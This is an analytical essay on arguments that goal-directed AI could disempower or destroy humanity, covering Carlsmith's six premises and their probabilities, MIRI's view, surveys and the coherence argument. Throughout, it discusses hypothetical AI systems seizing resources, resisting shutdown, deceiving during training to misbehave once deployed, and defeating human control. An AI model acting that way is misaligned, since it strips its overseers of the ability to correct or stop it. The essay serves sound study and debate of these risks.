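# Arguments that goal-directed AI would cause catastrophe: their premises and their images

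## Goals, optimisation and catastrophe: the terms of the argument

Some researchers argue that a sufficiently capable AI pursuing the wrong goal would take power from humanity or destroy it. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Ilya Sutskever, by one count the three most cited living scientists in AI, signed a statement that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that expects catastrophe, opens *The Problem*, its introduction to the subject, with that statement.

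The argument is that companies will probably build AI systems that pursue goals and outdo people at planning, research and persuasion, and that some of these systems may have goals nobody intended. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and if nobody can switch the system off. On this argument, a system capable enough to win the resulting conflict with people would leave humanity without control of its future, and might kill everyone in the process.

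Recent philosophical criticism has mainly targeted the middle sentence. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) describes work by the philosophers Gallow and Thorstad, who find the support for it inadequate, though neither claims to have shown that it is false. Tarsney defends a limited version and is unsure how hard it will be to give AI systems the goals people want them to have.

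In 1951 Alan Turing already expected machines to take control at some stage (Muehlhauser 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good reasoned that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so an "intelligence explosion" would follow (quoted in Gizmodo). That is how machines might outgrow their makers, but it gives them no reason to oppose them. Omohundro (2007) supplied one in *The Basic AI Drives* (in print 2008), arguing that even a system with a harmless goal will tend to protect itself and gather resources unless its designers counteract the tendency. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, divided the reasoning into two theses about intelligence and goals. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* developed the case at length, and Brundage (2015) judged it clearer and more rigorous than the earlier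 literature. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, set out the argument as numbered premises and gave each a probability.

According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), the company's systems can complete clearly specified research tasks that people assign them, including some that would take a skilled human several days. Their performance is uneven. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's November figures, in which agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs AI models.

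### What makes a system goal-directed

A goal-directed system chooses actions because it predicts they will bring about some outcome. Comparing four machines, from a thermostat to an AI agent, shows how much this definition depends on the word "predicts".

A thermostat switches on the boiler when a room is colder than its setting. People loosely say that it is trying to keep the house warm, but it has no representation of what the boiler will do to the room. If every window is open in January, the thermostat still keeps the boiler on, because it only follows a rule linking cold to boiler. Carlsmith excludes thermostats for this reason, along with forest fires and balls rolling downhill. Many proposed definitions of agency accidentally include fires, which tend quite robustly towards a certain result but have no model of the world with which to plan.

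A route planner has a model, which is a map with a predicted travel time for each road. It compares possible routes and returns the quickest. This is optimisation in the ordinary sense, a search among options for the one that scores best on some measure. But the planner does nothing to get anyone to the airport, and if the driver stops for lunch it only recalculates. Carlsmith sets aside systems that only generate plans in this way, but counts various self-driving cars, where a similar search controls the steering, as planners in the full sense.

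A chess program both predicts and acts. MIRI's example of goal-direction is Stockfish, the leading chess engine, which never plays weaker moves to spare an opponent and finds a new plan as soon as the old one is blocked. Keeping the end fixed while changing the means to get around obstacles is probably the best outward sign of goal-direction. But Stockfish models only the chessboard. *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), an essay from Responsible Intelligent Systems, a Utrecht University project, objects on this basis that a chess program's goal has no meaning outside the search space its makers defined, so extra computing power would never lead the program to act on the world beyond the game. That seems right for Stockfish. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) reasons that a chess robot should keep itself from being turned off, but this requires a robot whose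 model includes the off switch.

Suppose a company asks an AI agent to find out why its payments page has become slow, and leaves it to work for a day. The agent is a language model (a program that has learned from vast amounts of text) which other software runs in a loop with access to tools. In Tarsney's description, a person states an objective in ordinary language, the model draws up a plan, and the surrounding software carries out the plan and feeds back the results. The agent reads the code, guesses that a database query is at fault, rewrites the query, runs the tests, finds that two of them fail, and abandons the guess for a better one. Like Stockfish, it has a fixed end and flexible means, but it works among servers, passwords, budgets and colleagues who have to approve changes, rather than on a chessboard. A model that has learned from human writing contains a good deal of information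 about all of these.

The breadth of a system's model of the world matters more to the argument than its skill. Carlsmith calls the relevant property strategic awareness. A system has it if its model of the world is good enough to answer questions such as what would happen if it had more computing power, or if it tried to stop people from turning it off, and if it uses that same model when it plans. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, lacks strategic awareness however well it plays. A language model may answer both questions sensibly without using the answers in its own planning, so good answers in conversation don't establish whether it has strategic awareness.

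Writers also disagree about how long a system must pursue a goal. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) requires in its definition that a system pursue goals consistently over long periods. Carlsmith accepts a system that plans only while it has a task. The payments agent easily meets Carlsmith's standard, but it is debatable whether one day's work meets the stricter one.

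No instrument detects goals, and some researchers doubt that one could. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) examines attempts to infer goals from behaviour and to find them in a model's internal states. It concludes that neither approach gives an objective measure, and that calling a system goal-directed means only that a certain formal description fits it. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) accepts a description of that kind. It uses the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which allows us to describe a system as having beliefs and goals whenever doing so is useful, and it calls a system an agent to the extent that the system adapts its actions as if it had beliefs and goals.

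The catastrophe argument requires only that a system behave as if it had goals. A program that reliably works around every obstacle to an outcome is just as hard to stop whether or not it has anything that could be called a desire, and MIRI says explicitly that goal-oriented behaviour requires no human-like emotions. This standard is somewhat vague in borderline cases. Carlsmith asks only that a system be close enough to a planner for people to predict its behaviour by treating it as one, and lists a lack of clarity about these concepts among the most likely ways for such arguments to mislead.

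### Final and instrumental goals

A final goal is something a person wants for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is something a person wants because it helps to reach a final goal. Hardly anyone wants to file a tax return for its own sake. People file because the penalties for not filing would get in the way of things they do want, such as keeping the family home. In this example, keeping the home is a final goal and filing the return is an instrumental one. If the government abolished the tax, people would no longer want to file, but they would still want to keep their homes.

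The example is adapted from Bostrom, who uses tax returns to criticise Omohundro's word "drive". The word suggests an inner urge, like hunger, that a person may or may not have the willpower to resist. Nobody has a drive to file taxes, but nearly everyone with an income files them, because people with very different lives all have a reason to. The instrumental convergence thesis is that capable AI systems would likewise share instrumental goals, such as survival and resources, whatever their final goals.

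Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. Intelligence in this sense helps an agent choose good instrumental goals but does not determine its final goals. Bostrom can therefore imagine a superintelligence (an AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive tasks) whose only final goal is to calculate the decimals of pi. He can grant that such a life might be pointless, even irrational in some deep sense, because the machine could still be extremely good at achieving that goal. The orthogonality thesis generalises this example to the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. The thesis concerns only which combinations are possible, not which ones engineers are likely to produce.

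### Expected utility

Decision theorists have a standard way to make "choosing the best means" exact. An expected-utility maximiser assigns each possible outcome a number, its utility, and picks the action with the highest probability-weighted average. For an action *a*, with outcomes *o*, the average is

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* given *a*) × u(*o*)

where P is the probability of the outcome if the agent takes the action, u is its utility, and the sum runs over all the outcomes. The utilities record how the agent ranks outcomes and by how much. They need not measure pleasure or money.

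Suppose the agent with the slow payments page works this way. It can apply a quick patch or rewrite the whole component.

| Outcome | Utility | Probability with patch | Probability with rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page is fast again | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Page is somewhat faster | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Page is as slow as before | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The patch has an expected utility of 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, and the rewrite has 0.5 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.62. The agent therefore rewrites the component, even though a rewrite is three times as likely as the patch to achieve nothing. If the agent valued a somewhat faster page at 0.8 instead of 0.6, the patch would win by 0.72 to 0.66. The facts and the agent's skill are the same in both cases, so the change in behaviour comes entirely from what the agent values.

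The table also has no row for effects on a colleague's work. If the rewrite would wipe out a week of a colleague's unsaved work, it would still score 0.62 and the agent would still choose it. A maximiser gives no weight to anything its utility function omits, and much of the concern about powerful optimisers starts from this fact.

How closely real systems resemble maximisers is a separate question. Tarsney adopts the expected-utility model but calls it a substantive assumption, and doubts the usual argument that training must push advanced systems towards it. According to that argument, agents who choose in any other way can suffer sure losses, and training would eliminate such behaviour. Carlsmith tries to do without the model. Expected utility is best treated as a tool for stating some versions of the argument precisely. A version that needs only planning and objectives does not depend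 on how well the model fits real systems.

### Misalignment, malfunction, misuse and malice

A system is misaligned when it has goals that its makers or users did not intend and would not want. Many AI failures are not misalignment. Carlsmith imagines a system whose designer wants it to make money on the stock market, and which buys a share that then falls. The designer did not intend the loss, but the system was pursuing the goal it was given and misjudged the price, so the failure is a malfunction or incompetence. A misaligned system competently pursues the wrong goal. Carlsmith compares it to an employee who steals from the company, rather than one who gives a bad presentation. Greater ability would improve the presentation, but it would also make the employee better at stealing, which is why misalignment worries people more as systems become more capable.

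In misuse, the bad goal belongs to a person. If a fraudster tells an agent to empty strangers' bank accounts and it does, the agent has done what its user intended. Misuse on a large enough scale could also be catastrophic, but the case for worrying about it does not depend on machines acquiring goals of their own.

The argument does not require the system to be malicious, in the sense of wanting people to suffer. MIRI gives the example of an AI whose goal is to move a ball up a hill. For that AI, a person standing in the way is an obstacle, just as a wall is. Carlsmith likewise says that an AI need not feel anything like hatred to harm people. It would be enough for people to threaten its objectives or compete with it for resources.

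Carlsmith gives no rigorous way to tell whether a failure comes from a system's objectives or from something else, and doubts that the distinction will always be deep. For example, a developer might release a system despite thinking it quite likely to grab power in ways nobody wants. Carlsmith counts the resulting behaviour as unintended, but concedes that this classification isn't especially principled. An ordinary observer would probably blame the developer as well as the machine, and the definition of misalignment allows that.

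### Disaster, disempowerment and extinction

Most misalignment would fall far short of catastrophe. In another of Carlsmith's examples, an AI runs the electrical grid for two towns, and a flaw in its objectives leads it to supply only one of them during certain storms. People in the town without power might die. But the system does not break into other computers to improve its calculations, and it does not resist when engineers remove it, so they can find the fault and correct it.

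An AI failure would differ from other accidents if the AI sought power, meaning the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes. A reactor meltdown does terrible damage, but, as Carlsmith points out, the contamination is not trying to spread or to avoid being cleaned up. A power-seeking AI would resist the people trying to contain the damage, and it might be more intelligent than they are. Even that need not end in catastrophe. Carlsmith counts a failure as high-impact if it does more than a trillion dollars of damage, and he treats whether power-seeking on that scale would go on to defeat humanity as a whole as a further question.

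Disempowerment is humanity's lasting loss of control over its own future, whether or not people survive. Billions of people might live on, even in comfort, but be unable to change how AI systems ran the world. Extinction is the death of everyone. MIRI expects extinction if developers build superintelligence with anything like present methods. Carlsmith's argument requires only disempowerment, a condition that is easier to meet because it also covers futures in which people survive.

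An existential catastrophe is human extinction or another permanent loss of most of humanity's future value. Carlsmith takes the idea from the philosopher Toby Ord, who defines it as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. A war or plague could kill hundreds of millions of people without qualifying, if the survivors were able to rebuild. Human disempowerment would normally qualify, but saying so requires a value judgement as well as a forecast. Someone who expected the AI systems in charge to create a splendid future, perhaps because the systems were themselves conscious and happy, could accept every other step of the argument and reject this one. Carlsmith leaves room for people knowingly deciding to share power with AI systems, but he objects to systems imposing such an outcome on people who never chose it.

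## The argument written out as premises, and the probability it yields

People who reject the catastrophe argument do so at different points. Some doubt that anyone will build the systems it describes, some doubt that those systems would have dangerous goals, and others think people would win the resulting conflict. Carlsmith separated these points by writing the argument as six premises about the years up to 2070, which he restated more briefly in 2025. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, gives them short labels:

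1. Possibility: It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that outdo the best humans at some tasks that bring real power today, such as science, military strategy or persuasion, and that also plan and have strategic awareness.
2. Incentives: There are strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
3. Alignment difficulty: It is much harder to build systems of this kind that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy.
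4. Power-seeking: Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, and together they cause more than a trillion dollars of damage.
5. Disempowerment: This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
6. Catastrophe: This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe.

In Carlsmith's sense of "incentives", people can have an incentive to build something with a property that nobody wants. His example is a market where flammable tables are the most efficient to make. Manufacturers then have an incentive to make flammable tables, even if every customer would prefer a fireproof one. Similarly, a company might want only a good research assistant, and find that the best one it can build is a strategic planner.

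The alignment difficulty premise claims more than that alignment is hard. A system counts as safe enough if it would behave well in the situations it will actually face, so its makers can succeed by limiting its abilities or watching it closely, without giving it perfect goals. A system that openly misbehaves in testing does little to support the premise, because few developers would want to release it. Carlsmith expects perfect alignment to be very difficult but still thinks the premise is more likely false than true.

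Thorstad lists opponents of several premises. Some writers question whether anyone could build such powerful systems by 2070. Others would accept that humanity will be disempowered but deny that this is a catastrophe, for example because humanity's successors might be wiser and more numerous. Thorstad argues against the instrumental convergence thesis, which the usual defences of the premises about alignment difficulty and power-seeking both rely on.

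### Multiplying the estimates

Carlsmith gave each premise a probability on the assumption that all the earlier ones are true. The 40% for alignment difficulty, for example, applies only to futures in which people can build these systems and have strong incentives to do so. This condition lets Carlsmith multiply the probabilities. Thorstad drops the condition and treats the premises as separate claims, which is fine for discussing whether each is true. But multiplying the probabilities of separate claims is valid only if the claims are independent, and these probably aren't, since two of them rest on the same thesis.

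The first column of figures below holds Carlsmith's original estimates from 2021. The other two follow from them by arithmetic.

| Premise | Probability if all earlier premises are true | Probability that the argument holds up to here | Probability that this is the first premise to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility | 65% | 65% | 35% |
| Incentives | 80% | 52% | 13% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 20.8% | 31.2% |
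| Power-seeking | 65% | 13.5% | 7.3% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5.4% | 8.1% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 0.3% |

The product is about 5%. The last column breaks down the other 95%. In 35% of futures, nobody can build such systems by 2070. In another 31%, people can build them and want to, but making them safe enough is not much harder. In only about 8% of futures do AI systems cause enormous damage before people stop them. So Carlsmith's original optimism depended more on the problem never arising, or being manageable, than on people successfully fighting misaligned systems.

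The total is the product of the estimates, so doubling any one of them doubles it. Someone who put alignment difficulty at 80% instead of 40% would get 10.3%. Someone who put disempowerment at 10%, thinking it very hard to go from a trillion dollars of damage to the defeat of humanity, would get 1.3%. Being certain of the catastrophe premise would raise the total only to 5.4%. A reader who thinks recent progress has more or less settled the possibility and incentives premises can set both to 100%, which gives 9.9%.

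Small changes in the same direction compound quickly. Subtracting ten percentage points from every estimate lowers the overall probability to 1.6%. Adding ten points to each of the first five, and treating the last as certain, raises it to 12.7%. Two reasonable people might differ this much on any one premise without noticing much of a disagreement, but differing this much on all of them makes one person's estimate of the risk nearly eight times the other's.

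Carlsmith ran a similar test with low and high estimates, and the total ranged from about 0.1% to about 40%. He also thought 5% was slightly too low, because a catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true. For instance, someone might release a dangerous system by accident, or build one out of scientific curiosity when there was no strong incentive to. He would have added a percentage point or two for such cases. In May 2022 he raised the overall estimate to more than 10% in a note, without giving new figures for the premises.

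### Versions with fewer premises

*The Problem* (MIRI, 2025) reaches a much more pessimistic conclusion from four claims: AI abilities will not stop at the human level, a superintelligence is very likely to behave in a goal-oriented way, it is very likely to pursue the wrong goals, and building one with the wrong goals would be lethally dangerous. MIRI's research leadership would put the probability of human extinction above 90% if governments do not respond aggressively and soon.

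Part of the gap between 5% and 90% arises because the two figures cover different futures. Carlsmith's original 5% includes every future up to 2070, even those in which nobody can build the systems or governments step in, while MIRI's 90% excludes futures with an aggressive policy response. If we assume the possibility and incentives premises are true, Carlsmith's figure rises to 9.9%, so most of the gap remains. The gap is also wider than it looks, since MIRI's figure is for extinction and Carlsmith's is for disempowerment, a less demanding outcome. The main disagreement is over how hard alignment is and how likely people are to contain a failure.

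Both versions require that developers build very capable systems, that these systems pursue goals, that some of the goals are wrong, and that people lose the conflict that follows. Both also require a premise linking wrong goals to power-seeking. Tarsney's limited defence of instrumental convergence and Thorstad's attack on it both concern this premise, so their dispute matters to both versions.

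MIRI has no separate premise about incentives. It says that goal-oriented behaviour is economically useful and that AI companies are trying to produce it, but its deeper reason for expecting goal-directed AI is that solving problems over a long period is essentially the same as pursuing a goal. Carlsmith is less sure. He has a 20% doubt about incentives, mainly because collections of specialised systems might do the work without any single system planning or understanding its strategic position. If MIRI is right that the ability to solve long problems comes with goal-direction, that possibility is mostly ruled out.

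*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* adds the condition that some AI systems must be aware that they are AI systems and know whether they are in training or deployed. A system would need this knowledge to behave well during training and badly afterwards. Carlsmith counts such deception as only one way for a dangerous system to reach the public. A developer might also misjudge how well it can control a profitable system, or knowingly release a dangerous one because competitors are about to release theirs. The argument can therefore hold without deceptive systems, though it would lose one of the most commonly cited ways for a dangerous system to be released.

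A sudden jump in capability is another element that only some versions need. Carlsmith disagrees with the view, which people sometimes hold, that it is essential. His six premises don't mention how quickly AI improves, although he thinks rapid improvement would leave less time to learn from failures. It is less clear whether MIRI's argument needs a sudden jump. One critic, in the online discussion of MIRI's essay, argued that its confident conclusion depends on a very fast transition. The critic thought that if AI systems of roughly human ability existed for three years before superintelligence, people could use them in safety work, and an AI takeover would look about three times less likely.

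A defender of the essay answered with a story about a city that raises a dragon. However slowly the dragon grows, there comes a first day on which it could burn the city down, and everything its keepers know about it comes from the time when it couldn't. The critic accepted that no plan can remove this risk, but replied that the story doesn't make failure probable. New conditions don't always cause failure, since machines built in America usually work in Australia, so the critic wanted to know which differences between the weak dragon and the strong one would make the earlier lessons useless. The critic's argument seems better. Slow growth does leave a dangerous first test, as the defender says, but how dangerous it is depends on details missing from the story.

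### Whether catastrophe or survival needs more to go right

Nate Soares of MIRI, in a 2021 review of Carlsmith's report, put the probability of the same catastrophe above 77%. For six premises to multiply to 77%, each would need a probability of almost 96%. Soares objected to the method as well as to the individual numbers.

A long chain of premises biases the result downward, because people hesitate to call any claim about the future more than 90% likely. Six premises at 90% give a total of 53%, and twelve give 28%, so an author could halve the estimated risk by splitting the same argument into more premises. Carlsmith acknowledges this problem and adds that it is hard to properly imagine the earlier premises having come true. The probability of disempowerment, for example, is conditional on misaligned systems having already done a trillion dollars of damage, so a person who pictures today's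 world when estimating it will probably give the wrong number.

The other part of the objection is that Carlsmith may be wrong to treat catastrophe as conjunctive, meaning that it happens only if several things are all true. Soares thinks it more natural to treat catastrophe as disjunctive, so that any one of several failures would be enough to cause it. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* similarly complains that Carlsmith's breakdown leads readers to ask whether humanity will avoid a catastrophe, when they could ask whether humanity will reach a state in which one is extremely unlikely.

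Reaching such a state could require several things to go right. For example, researchers might have to find a reliable way to give AI systems the intended goals, and find it before anyone builds a system that could win a conflict with people. The method might have to work on that system at the first attempt and keep working as its successors improved. Every leading developer might have to use it, including those in a hurry, and governments might have to stop everyone else. If each of these six things had an 80% chance, given the ones before it, the chance of all six would be only about 26%. The risk would then be about 74%, even though each step was likely to succeed.

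A person with perfectly consistent beliefs would get the same answer from both calculations, because the probability of catastrophe and the probability of avoiding it must add up to 100%. The two sides disagree about what happens if nobody does anything special. MIRI holds that most goals a superintelligence could have would be very bad for people, and that most states of the world it could aim for would be incompatible with human life. It also calls it a fallacy to infer that good outcomes are as likely as bad ones because we don't know what such a system would do. People would therefore survive only if every safeguard held. Carlsmith expects smaller failures to come first and people to respond with recalls, laws and better methods, so he thinks people would lose control only if one safeguard after another failed. The choice of framing therefore determines much of the answer before anyone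 estimates a premise.

Carlsmith replies that every way of dividing the argument into premises has its own bias. A version with one or two premises can hide that several separate things have to happen, and some events do require a long series of conditions. People who forecast wars and elections often break a question into steps because a vivid story can seem more likely than any of its parts. Carlsmith also reworked the argument with three premises, which he put at 65%, 35% and 20%. They multiply to 4.6%, almost the same as before.

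This check shows that the result isn't an automatic product of using six premises, but it is weak evidence beyond that. Carlsmith supplied both sets of numbers, had already settled on about 5%, and tried to keep the two sets consistent. He doubts that the check does much to remove the bias, because he was used to thinking in six premises. A better test would give different breakdowns to different people who had not yet formed a view of the overall probability.

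### What researchers and forecasters estimate

Katja Grace and colleagues have asked AI researchers directly for the overall probability of catastrophe, without splitting it into premises. In September 2026 they published answers that researchers gave in 2024. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) summarises the results. The survey covered 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. More than half saw at least a 10% chance of AI leading to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and 72% thought AI safety research should have a higher priority.

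This outcome is broader than Carlsmith's because it includes catastrophes that people cause by misusing AI, as well as those that follow from misaligned goals, and it isn't limited to the years before 2070. So a researcher could consistently answer 10% and accept Carlsmith's original 5%. Answers also vary with the version of the question. In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), an earlier round in the same series with 2,778 respondents, the share who gave at least 10% ranged from 38% to 51% across versions.

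About 15% of the researchers invited to the 2023 round took part, and people with strong views about AI risk may have been more willing to reply. Being good at building AI systems also doesn't make someone good at predicting how those systems will affect the world. Alexander thinks the numbers would probably be higher today than in 2024, which is plausible but a guess. The surveys are good evidence that concern about extinction is common among AI researchers, but much weaker evidence about how large the risk is.

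Superforecasters, who have unusually good records on questions that are settled within a few years, have given far lower figures. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022 and reported in 2023, their median probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38%, about an eighth of the 3% median among the AI experts who took part. Neither group had a record of success with forecasts that far ahead. Both groups gave their figures before the release of ChatGPT, so the figures are now mainly of historical interest.

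The Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a newer project involving the psychologist and forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, uses AI programs to make forecasts. According to *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026), the programs put the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050, and the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2050 at 8.5%. Extinction would have to be less likely than the deaths of a billion people, so these forecasts are well below MIRI's. However, they don't cover a future in which people lose control and survive, which Carlsmith's disempowerment premise includes.

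### Whether the numbers mean anything

Some critics think it is a mistake to put a probability on AI catastrophe at all. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, argues against Alexander, whose estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity range from one in five to one in three. Pinker is quoted calling such figures "moods with decimal points" in Robbins (2026), *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*.

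An earlier essay by Pinker gives the reasoning behind this view. Nobody can replay history thousands of times and count how often a disaster happens, so a probability for a very rare event mostly reflects how confident the assessor feels. Statistics from past disasters, such as wars and cyberattacks, don't help much, because the most extreme cases are too few and too irregular to extrapolate from reliably. This objection applies to low estimates, such as 0.38%, as well as high ones, such as 30%.

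Carlsmith had already conceded much of this. He wrote that his central estimate moved between about 1% and 10% "depending on my mood", among other things, and that the premises were too imprecise for a prediction market. He also noted that most of the people he discussed the subject with had come to it because they were concerned about the risk, and that very specific visions of the future generally turn out to be wrong.

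He defends using numbers by arguing that words are worse. Two people might agree that there is a "significant risk" without noticing that one means 1% and the other 40%. If they gave a number for each premise, they would see that they disagree, and where. Anyone who decides how much to spend on safety, or whether to slow development down, is already acting on some estimate of the risk, even if they refuse to give a number.

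That defence works best among people who know how tentative the speaker's number is. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objects that the public does not know this. When a senior researcher at an AI company says "10%", most people take it for an expert estimate. But nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI, and no established field has a record of predicting one.

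Valentine (2026), in *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"*, has some sympathy with both sides. Among people used to expressing subjective uncertainty as a probability, a 20% chance of extinction means roughly that it seems unlikely but far from impossible. Most people meet probabilities in weather forecasts, surgery odds and opinion polls, where a well-understood procedure produces the figure, and they reasonably assume that one produced this figure too. Valentine compares a researcher who gives such a figure to a financial adviser who tells a client that a portfolio has a 0.05% chance of going bust, and later admits to having guessed. The client would be angry, even if the guess was sincere. The comparison is a good reason to explain where a number came from, but it doesn't show that the number is wrong.

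*Enlightened Concerns of Tomorrow*, a response to Pinker's earlier writing, offers another reply: uncertainty about a risk estimate adds to the case for concern. If someone cannot decide between 0.1% and 40%, the two ends of Carlsmith's range, and gives them equal weight, the overall risk is about 20%, four times Carlsmith's original estimate. The calculation is correct, but it depends on whether 40% deserves as much weight as 0.1%. Without an argument for the high figure, anyone could make an imagined disaster look urgent by claiming to be very unsure about it.

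The usual way to test a forecaster's numbers is to define the event precisely, set a deadline and wait. As Harford points out, this method is unsatisfactory for a forecast that everyone will die. The Automatic AI Risks Outlook tries to get around the problem by also forecasting smaller losses, starting at a billion pounds or a thousand lives. People can observe whether those losses happen, which may tell them something about the larger risks.

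Harford also doubts that an accurate total would be much use. He retells a story about a large maker of mainframe computers, whose planners carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but never seriously asked what form that power would take, and so gave little thought to laptops and games consoles. A single probability of catastrophe has the same weakness, because it doesn't show which step is likely to go wrong. Carlsmith's premises do, and some of them can be checked before it is too late to matter. For instance, it should be obvious whether companies are deploying strategic planners and whether misaligned systems have done a trillion dollars of damage.

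## Whether advanced AI will pursue goals at all

The catastrophe argument applies only to AI systems that pursue outcomes in the world over long periods, without a natural stopping point. A system that answers a question and then does nothing until someone asks another doesn't fit this description, however clever its answers are.

The goal must also be open-ended, meaning that the system can never finish with it, either because more is always better, as with making money, or because the work never stops, as with keeping a website online. A system maximises a goal at the expense of everything else if no damage it does along the way counts against success. Most people have open-ended goals but don't maximise any of them like this. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, for example, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the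 rule of law and other people's welfare.

Stockfish has a goal and maximises it, since it will sacrifice any piece for a better chance of winning. But the goal isn't open-ended, because Stockfish has nothing left to do once the game is won, lost or drawn.

The coding agent working on the slow payments page also has a goal it can finish. If its manager told it to keep the page fast from now on, the goal would be open-ended, and the agent would always have something to guard against, such as heavier traffic or a colleague's careless update. Whether it would maximise speed at the expense of everything else depends on what else it gives weight to. An agent that leaves the page slow for an hour while it waits for a colleague's approval is not putting speed above everything else.

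An assistant that has to copy 200 invoices into a spreadsheet and then stop will keep to that limited task only if it isn't a strict maximiser. Suppose its utility is 1 if the spreadsheet is completely correct and 0 if not, and it is 98% sure of success when it reaches the last invoice. Checking everything again would raise this to 99%, and another check would raise it to 99.5%. Because checking doesn't reduce its utility, a strict maximiser carries on for as long as checking helps at all. It even has a reason to take over more computers to check with. If each check reduced its utility by 0.008, it would check once, for a gain of 0.01, and then stop, because the next check would gain only 0.005. A simpler safeguard would be a rule that ends the program after the last invoice, however sure the assistant is.

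The catastrophe argument doesn't require AI to be a maximiser, because a system could be dangerous if it merely put its goal ahead of leaving people in control. But some writers argue that intelligence itself pushes systems towards maximising. If they are right, the premise that advanced AI will pursue goals holds whatever developers want to build.

### The coherence argument

Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, a prominent statement of this view, opens with the question of why an AI would care that expected utility is popular with academics. The usual answer is that an agent that chooses any other way can lose things it values and get nothing in return.

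AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* illustrates this with an agent that prefers an apple to a pear, a pear to a quince, and a quince to an apple. Suppose it starts with an apple and £3, and will pay 10p for each swap to a fruit it prefers.

| Trade | Fruit it now holds | Money left |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | Apple | £3.00 |
| Pays to swap apple for quince | Quince | £2.90 |
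| Pays to swap quince for pear | Pear | £2.80 |
| Pays to swap pear for apple | Apple | £2.70 |

Suppose an agent prefers an apple to a pear, a pear to a quince, and a quince to an apple, and will pay a little for each swap. After ten rounds of trading it has the same apple and no money. Philosophers call this a money pump. An expected-utility maximiser that cares about fruit and money is immune to it, because it ranks options by numerical utility, and such a ranking can't be circular. If an apple is worth 3, a pear 2 and a quince 1, the agent will never pay to swap its apple for a quince.

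The argument then extends the fruit example to AI. Developers want competent systems, and a system that wastes resources is less competent, so training and competition should remove this behaviour. Advanced systems would therefore act like expected-utility maximisers.

### Why the argument falls short

AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* responds to the AI researcher Rohin Shah, who objects that any behaviour maximises some utility function. A robot that lies on the floor twitching maximises the function that gives 1 to exactly those twitches and 0 to everything else. Likewise, if the fruit trader values making swaps and cares nothing for fruit or money, it got what it wanted for its £3. The money pump reveals a mistake only if we already assume that the trader cares about what it ends up with.

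AI Impacts replies that systems are still under pressure to become more coherent. A system will get more of whatever it cares about by pursuing it consistently, so a system with muddled goals should tend to become less muddled. Fernandez, in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, adds that if it is a good idea to model something as an expected-utility maximiser, its behaviour will also look goal-directed. The twitching robot is not worth modelling this way, because nobody could write down its utility function without already knowing every twitch. Both replies seem right, but they leave a more modest argument, which explains how a system with goals might come to pursue them more efficiently but not why it would have goals in the first place.

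Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, attacks the mathematics. Writers on AI safety often cite theorems supposedly proving that only expected-utility maximisers are safe from such losses. Thornley went through the theorems and found that none of them proves this. The best known is the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, according to which an agent's preferences fit expected-utility maximisation exactly when they meet four conditions:

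- Completeness: given any two options, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it also prefers a gamble that might yield A to the same gamble with B in A's place.
- Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is better than B, and another is worse.

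The theorem does not concern sure losses. The complete class theorem does concern strategies that are worse than an available alternative, but it assumes completeness and transitivity. Defending the four conditions by appeal to losses requires a money pump for each, and Thornley argues that there is no successful one for completeness.

An agent violates completeness if it has options it can't compare. Thornley's example is a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Someone indifferent between them would choose the egg if a dollar were added to it, but someone who can't compare them might still be unable to decide.

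Suppose an agent of the second sort has the egg and a dollar. It might swap them for the album, and then swap the album for the egg alone, which leaves it a dollar poorer. It can avoid this loss by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. After giving up the egg and the dollar, it would refuse the egg alone and keep the album. Following this policy never requires it to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming and it can think ahead. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson has devised money pumps for the other three conditions, but they assume completeness, so they don't work against this agent.

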